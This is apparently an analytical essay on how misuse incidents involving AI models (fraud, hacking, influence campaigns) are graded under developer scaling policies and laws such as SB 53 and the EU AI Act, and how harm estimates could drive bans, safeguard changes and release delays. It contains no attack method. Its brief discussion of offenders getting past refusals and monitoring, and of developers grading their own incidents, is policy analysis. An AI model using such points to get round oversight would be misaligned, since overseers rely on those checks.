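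Material contribution is a looser test than the counterfactual one, because a model can contribute materially to an attack that the attackers would otherwise have carried out with a rival's model. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, such as in a library book, but not if the only other sources are general-purpose AI models, such as a competitor's chatbot.

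*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither deadline leaves much time to work out what the offenders would have done without AI, so the first report will mostly have to describe what happened.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

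- *two days* for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- *five days* for a serious cybersecurity breach
- *ten days* for a death
- *15 days* for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment.

A developer that has signed the code must report an incident if it establishes a causal link between the incident and its model, or has reasonable grounds to suspect one. It doesn't have to show that the harm would have been smaller without AI. The hacktivist's theft of political data from European organisations might well qualify as a serious breach. The code also requires developers to describe the resulting harm, which misuse reports often leave out.

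It is less clear whether the EU rules cover fraud. Losing one's savings could count as serious harm to property, but the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and a chatbot that writes a persuasive message for a scammer may be working as designed.

### Where fraud and influence operations fall

The table compares the main severity tests. The last column lists the most direct consequence that a misuse incident could have under each.

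| Rule | Level of harm | Baseline or causal test | Possible consequence of a misuse incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Catastrophe | For new weapons, a world with only 2023's AI models | New evidence in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools such as those available in 2021 | A review of safeguards |
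| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | Material contribution | A report within 15 days |
| EU AI Act and code | One death, or serious harm of several other kinds | Direct or indirect cause, or reasonable suspicion of one | A report within 2 to 15 days |

Fraud falls far below the first three levels. At $9,000 a day, the upper end of the earlier estimate for "Date Bait", the gang would need about 300 years to steal $1 billion. Losses in all the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, less than California's threshold for a single incident, although the FBI's label misses most uses of AI. Losses from all online crime reported to the FBI that year were $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean.

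Fraud's total contribution to AI risk could still be large. Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI could add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses, mostly through scams and other common attacks. That is about a third of $200 billion, and their highest estimate for a model with downloadable weights exceeds $200 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't limited to a single incident, so losses on that scale might count if OpenAI added them together. California's definition doesn't allow adding losses across incidents.

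Some hacking cases come closer to California's $1 billion threshold. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole data on roughly 200 customers of one software company. If each customer had lost $4 million, as Anterola and colleagues assumed for a ransomware attack on a large company, the total would have been $800 million. Losses from stolen data are often smaller, but a slightly larger breach of the same kind could pass $1 billion. California's law might then apply, depending on whether the state treated the breach as one incident and how closely the hackers had supervised the model.

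Changing the dollar limit wouldn't extend these rules to influence operations. "Dark Clark" reached Category Five on the Breakout Scale, but that category has no equivalent in deaths, injuries or property losses. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and a campaign that breached fundamental-rights law might be reportable. For most influence operations, though, neither the developer's policy nor the law sets a level of spread or persuasion at which anyone has to reconsider a model's release.

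## How a harm estimate should change a scaling decision

After a misuse incident, a developer could ban the people behind it, tighten a safeguard, restrict who can use the model, delay the next release or pause training. Few policies or laws specify how much harm should lead to which response. A single figure for harm wouldn't be enough to choose a response, because these decisions depend on different quantities.

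### Which quantity each decision needs

Each decision is a choice between two futures, so the useful estimate is the difference in harm between them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar point about AI risk in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the probability of disaster from building AI depends on developers' safeguards and on whether they hold models back, rather than being fixed.

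| Decision | Quantity | What the developer needs to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban an offender | Averted harm | How much more harm these people would do if they kept their accounts |
| Tighten a safeguard | Attributable harm | How much the model adds to what offenders could do with other tools |
| Restrict access | Attributable harm | The same, for everyone who would lose access |
| Delay a release | Warning value | How much more dangerous the next model now looks |
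| Pause training | Warning value | The same, including dangers that arise before release |

The table leaves out realised harm because a decision made today can't undo it. There is no need to ban a gang that stole $5 million and then disbanded, but one that is about to message 50,000 pensioners should be banned at once, even if it has stolen nothing yet. People who judge incidents by harm are therefore largely right about bans, as long as they look at the harm still to come. Past losses still matter for compensation, for legal reports and as evidence of what offenders will do next.

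Attributable harm would be the wrong measure here, as a case described by Gomez and colleagues shows. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. AI was not among the causes, so the attributable harm is zero, but alerting the police might have saved lives.

Attributable harm is the right measure for safeguards because a filter can't prevent thefts that would have happened without the model, as with the large gang in the earlier example. Restricting access usually burdens honest users more than a filter does, so it has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile.

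The estimate has to include harm that hasn't happened yet. Nobody fell ill because of the chikungunya request that Anthropic blocked, but a small chance of an epidemic could justify a strict filter.

Delaying the next model does nothing for victims of the current one. What matters is how far the incident changes the forecast:

warning value = expected harm from the next model given the incident − expected harm from it before the incident

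The developer then compares the new forecast, not just the change, with the cost of delay.

### Four possible rules

One rule is to act when expected harm passes a threshold. Anterola and colleagues credit this idea to Koessler and others, who in 2024 recommended basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. They estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. Keeping that below $1 billion would mean cutting offenders' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. An auditor could test whether a developer had met this limit by measuring how often people get past its identity checks, monitoring and refusals. Anterola and colleagues want such calculations to inform capability thresholds, but not to decide releases on their own.

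Another rule is to agree on triggers in advance. Gomez and colleagues designed a framework to decide when countries should coordinate. It sorts incidents into ones to escalate, ones that merit an alert and ones to discard. Help with a biological weapon, theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control leads to escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm, just as a single case of smallpox obliges a country to notify the World Health Organization. A developer could use the same design to make release decisions.

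The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the main argument for fixed triggers. Anthropic's policy relies heavily on "strong arguments" for safety, and a company that only has to convince itself "can always do that" if enough depends on it. Fixed triggers force the company to act, or at least to admit that it broke its own rule.

Triggers can depend on very little evidence, though. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on a simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero. They test this with the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run won't trigger the safeguards. But the lower end of their chosen interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run in ten would still trigger them.

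A developer could instead use incidents to update the probabilities in a risk model. Suppose the developer assumes that hackers succeed in 10% of attempts on small organisations, and gives that assumption as much weight as 50 observed attempts. The developer then learns of the French-speaking hacktivist, who got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The new estimate is (5 + 14) / (50 + 42), or about 21%, which roughly doubles the expected harm. Since developers tend to publish striking cases, an analyst might give this one only a fifth of its weight, which lowers the estimate to about 13%. Anterola and colleagues hope that legally required incident reports will improve their own inputs in this way. The weakness of this rule is that no single incident requires anyone to act.

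The most cautious rule is to act on the upper end of the range, such as the level of harm that the developer thinks has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. This suits irreversible harm, and it gives developers a reason to collect data, because a narrower range usually has a lower upper end. But most ranges are very wide (the estimates for the dating-app network differed by a factor of 400), so this rule could restrict a lot of harmless activity until someone obtained better figures.

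### When a better estimate is worth waiting for

More information is valuable only if it could change the decision. Suppose an incident suggests that a hacking filter has a flaw, and there is a 20% chance that the flaw is serious. Releasing the next model with a serious flaw would cause $200 million of extra harm. Fixing the flaw first would take four weeks and cost customers and the company $12.5 million a week, or $50 million in total.

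Releasing now has an expected cost of $40 million (20% of $200 million), slightly less than fixing the filter first. If the developer could find out for certain whether the flaw was serious, it would pay for the fix only when necessary, and the expected cost would fall to $10 million. Knowing this is therefore worth $30 million, enough to justify delaying the release by up to 2.4 weeks to investigate.

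| Chance that the flaw is serious | Cost of releasing now | Cost of fixing first | Cost with certainty | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $50 million | $0.5 million | Under a day |
| 20% | $40 million | $50 million | $10 million | 2.4 weeks |
| 90% | $180 million | $50 million | $45 million | About 3 days |

Without much further study, the developer should release the model in the top-row case and start on the fix in the bottom-row case. An estimate is worth waiting for mainly when the options are close.

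Real investigations can also be wrong. If this one has an 80% chance of detecting a serious flaw and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, its value in the middle row falls from $30 million to $20 million, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to 1.6 weeks.

If the flawed model is already public, waiting also costs victims money. A developer rarely needs an estimate before banning an account, because a ban takes little effort and can be reversed on appeal. In the dating-app case, even the lowest estimate of users' losses would not have justified leaving the accounts open. Payment data would have been more useful for deciding how many investigators to assign to similar apps.

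### Three invented incidents under two rules

Suppose a developer discovers three operations in the same month:

- *An influence campaign.* A contractor fills 60 fake news sites with articles that reach 120,000 people in eight countries, but the campaign stays in Category Two. With the middle values used earlier for the Russian Twitter campaign, it changes about 336 minds. At $100 per persuaded voter, the earlier figure for traditional campaigning, that effect is worth about $34,000. This is a crude stand-in for harm.
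- *A fraud network.* A gang takes an average of $3,000 from each of 2,000 people in one country, or $6 million, but the police have confirmed only $400,000. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 that work out at about $19,300 per complaint, but people who lose small sums complain less often.
- *A novice's intrusions.* A teenager with no known training breaks into nine small companies in one country, and each spends $50,000 on repairs, for a total of $450,000.

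Under the expected-harm rule, the developer tightens a safeguard if the current model adds more than $10 million a year to the harm from that type of misuse. It delays the next model if releasing it would add more than another $50 million a year.

Under the fixed triggers, the developer holds the next release and reviews its safeguards if an incident causes confirmed losses above $1 million or affects at least 100,000 people across two or more countries. The thresholds for people and countries come from the EU's incident rules for financial firms, as Gomez and colleagues describe them.

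To estimate the current model's yearly harm, the developer multiplies the harm in each case by AI's share of it and by the number of similar operations it expects. It assumes 50 propaganda campaigns with an AI share of 30%, 40 fraud gangs with 25%, and 40 novices with 90%. It expects the next model to increase AI's contribution by 10% for propaganda and 5% for fraud.

The novice is harder to assess. Before the incident, the developer thought there was a 5% chance that its next model would let untrained people attack companies on a large scale, causing $300 million of harm a year. The developer would expect to see a case like this 60% of the time if the model would do this and 5% of the time if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the incident raises the probability to 39% and the expected harm from $15 million to $116 million a year.

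| | Influence campaign | Fraud network | Novice's intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | $34,000 | $6 million | $450,000 |
| Yearly harm attributable to the current model | $0.5 million | $60 million | $16 million |
| Yearly harm the next model would add | $0.05 million | $3 million | $116 million |
| Expected-harm rule | No change | Tighten the fraud filter | Tighten the hacking filter and delay the release |
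| Fixed triggers | Hold the release, review safeguards | No change | No change |

The rules give different results for all three incidents. The influence campaign sets off a trigger because it reached many people, although it probably persuaded few of them. The fraud doesn't set one off, because most of its losses are unconfirmed. The intrusions don't either, because the trigger list has no entry for untrained hackers. The developer could add one, but only after someone recognized the need for it.

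The results also depend on where the developer sets the triggers. The EU rules include a much lower threshold for losses, €100,000. At that threshold, all three incidents would delay the release, and so would many ordinary frauds.

The expected-harm rule accounts better for the novice, but its result depends on guesses. If investigators found that the teenager had worked at a security company, the case might be only twice as likely to occur if the worry is right as if it is wrong. The expected harm would then be $29 million, too little to justify a delay. It is therefore more important to investigate the teenager's background than the exact repair bills.

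Fraud would also be a reason to delay the release if the developer acted on the upper end of the range. If the next model might double AI's contribution to fraud instead of raising it by 5%, the upper estimate of the added harm would be $60 million.

A developer could sensibly combine the two rules. Fixed triggers suit weapons, stolen models and other cases where waiting for an estimate could be disastrous. Expected harm is a better guide for fraud and ordinary hacking, which are common enough to provide data and usually leave time to correct a mistake.

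### The pauses of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and, separately, had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

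*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation of the training delay. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, mainly so that Anthropic can improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. His statement covers only the delay, so misuse cases could still have contributed to Anthropic's doubts about its classifiers.

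A harm estimate could have helped most with the release pause. Suppose offenders would make 2,000 serious attempts a month to misuse the new model, the classifiers would miss 5% of them, and each miss would add $200,000 of harm beyond what existing models make possible. Release would then add $20 million of harm a month. If Anthropic needs two months to improve the classifiers whether or not the model is public, the pause averts $40 million of harm and is worthwhile if customers lose less than that by waiting. Past incidents are among the best evidence for the harm per miss, and they give a minimum for the number of misses.

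Misuse incidents are less relevant to the training delay, and people disagree about how much it achieves. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which it considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

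Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company continues the practice, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

But days of delay measure only one benefit of the extra work. Suppose the work also lowers the chance that someone steals the model from 5% to 4%, and a theft would cause $20 billion of harm. That reduction in risk averts $200 million of harm on average, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Misuse incidents could help estimate the harm from a theft, since a thief could run the model without filters. Attempted break-ins at AI companies would be better evidence about the chance of one.

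A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could rule out "safety-washing". Anthropic might, for example, have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. If Anthropic had published its estimates of the risk before the delay and its target for January, outsiders could at least check whether the company met its own standard.

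### Developers grade their own incidents

GovAI warns that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" in its Risk Reports. GovAI also says that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave the company reasons to understate danger. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have had to add expensive safeguards or pause. To use the policy's escape clause, it would have had to argue that the model added little risk, whether or not that was true.

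A harm estimate that could delay a release creates the same temptation. In the novice's case, a developer that wanted to go ahead could claim that the chance of such an incident, even if its worry were wrong, was 20% instead of 5%. That change alone lowers the expected harm from $116 million to $41 million, which is under the threshold, and outsiders would have no way to check the 20% figure.

Caution doesn't always cost a developer money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a developer might sometimes gain from making an incident look more serious than it was.

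Gomez and colleagues also point out that developers see most of the early signs of misuse but have the least reason to report them.

A common reporting form would make incidents easier to compare. For each serious case, the developer could give:

- the dates of the first known misuse and the ban
- how many people the operation reached and how many it harmed
- confirmed losses, listed separately from the offenders' own claims
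- low, middle and high estimates of attributable and averted harm
- the baseline for each estimate, such as no AI or the best open-weight model
- the one fact that would change the estimate most.

The form would need shared definitions. Gomez and colleagues look at OpenAI's figures on users with "risk factors for psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation" alongside Anthropic's on "disempowerment potential". The categories overlap, but nobody can add or compare the numbers.

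Outsiders also need access to the data behind the estimates. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If that access included misuse investigations, evaluators could re-estimate the harm from a random sample of incidents without publishing anyone's chats. If their estimates were typically three times the developer's, readers would have reason to doubt the developer's other figures.

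However, chat logs alone would not be enough. Gomez and colleagues note that a group of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence was uncovered by intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, not through AI companies' logs. For fraud, evaluators would also need records from banks and payment companies.

The most serious cases need an independent investigation. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which makes airlines less afraid of the findings. AI investigators could likewise leave fines to a separate body. Amodei wants a law that would require developers to disclose serious incidents and let the government block dangerous releases and training. Lifland supports both measures and accepts that decisions to block a model would involve contested judgements, but thinks letting the government decide is better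 than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

### The case against estimating harm

Some people might conclude that developers shouldn't estimate harm at all. One reason is that an estimate of $41 million against a threshold of $50 million looks like a clear answer, even if it rests on several guesses. Another is that a developer can use uncertainty as an excuse to delay, asking for another month to refine the figure while a dangerous model stays on sale.

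Estimates may also be biased towards harms that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds work better for deaths and property damage than for diffuse or cumulative harms. The estimated harm from the hypothetical influence campaign was only $34,000 because the calculation used the price of persuading voters, and it would have been the same if the campaign had frightened a dozen dissidents into silence.

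Developers can sometimes act without a figure for harm. Anterola and colleagues' proposed trigger would still apply if all their dollar estimates were wrong, because it depends on a change in what models can do.

Most decisions involve a judgement about harm, even if nobody writes it down. A developer that releases a model has in effect decided that the benefits are worth the risk. If it publishes its harm estimates, other people can find mistakes in them. It can also report harms that don't convert sensibly into other units, for example by counting the people who received threats or stopped speaking publicly.

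The risk that the harm estimate will be delayed is a reason to set a default. A developer could commit to restricting the relevant capability within 14 days of a serious incident, and to lifting the restriction only after an outside reviewer accepts the developer's estimate. The developer would then have a reason to finish the estimate quickly, because any delay would prolong the restriction.
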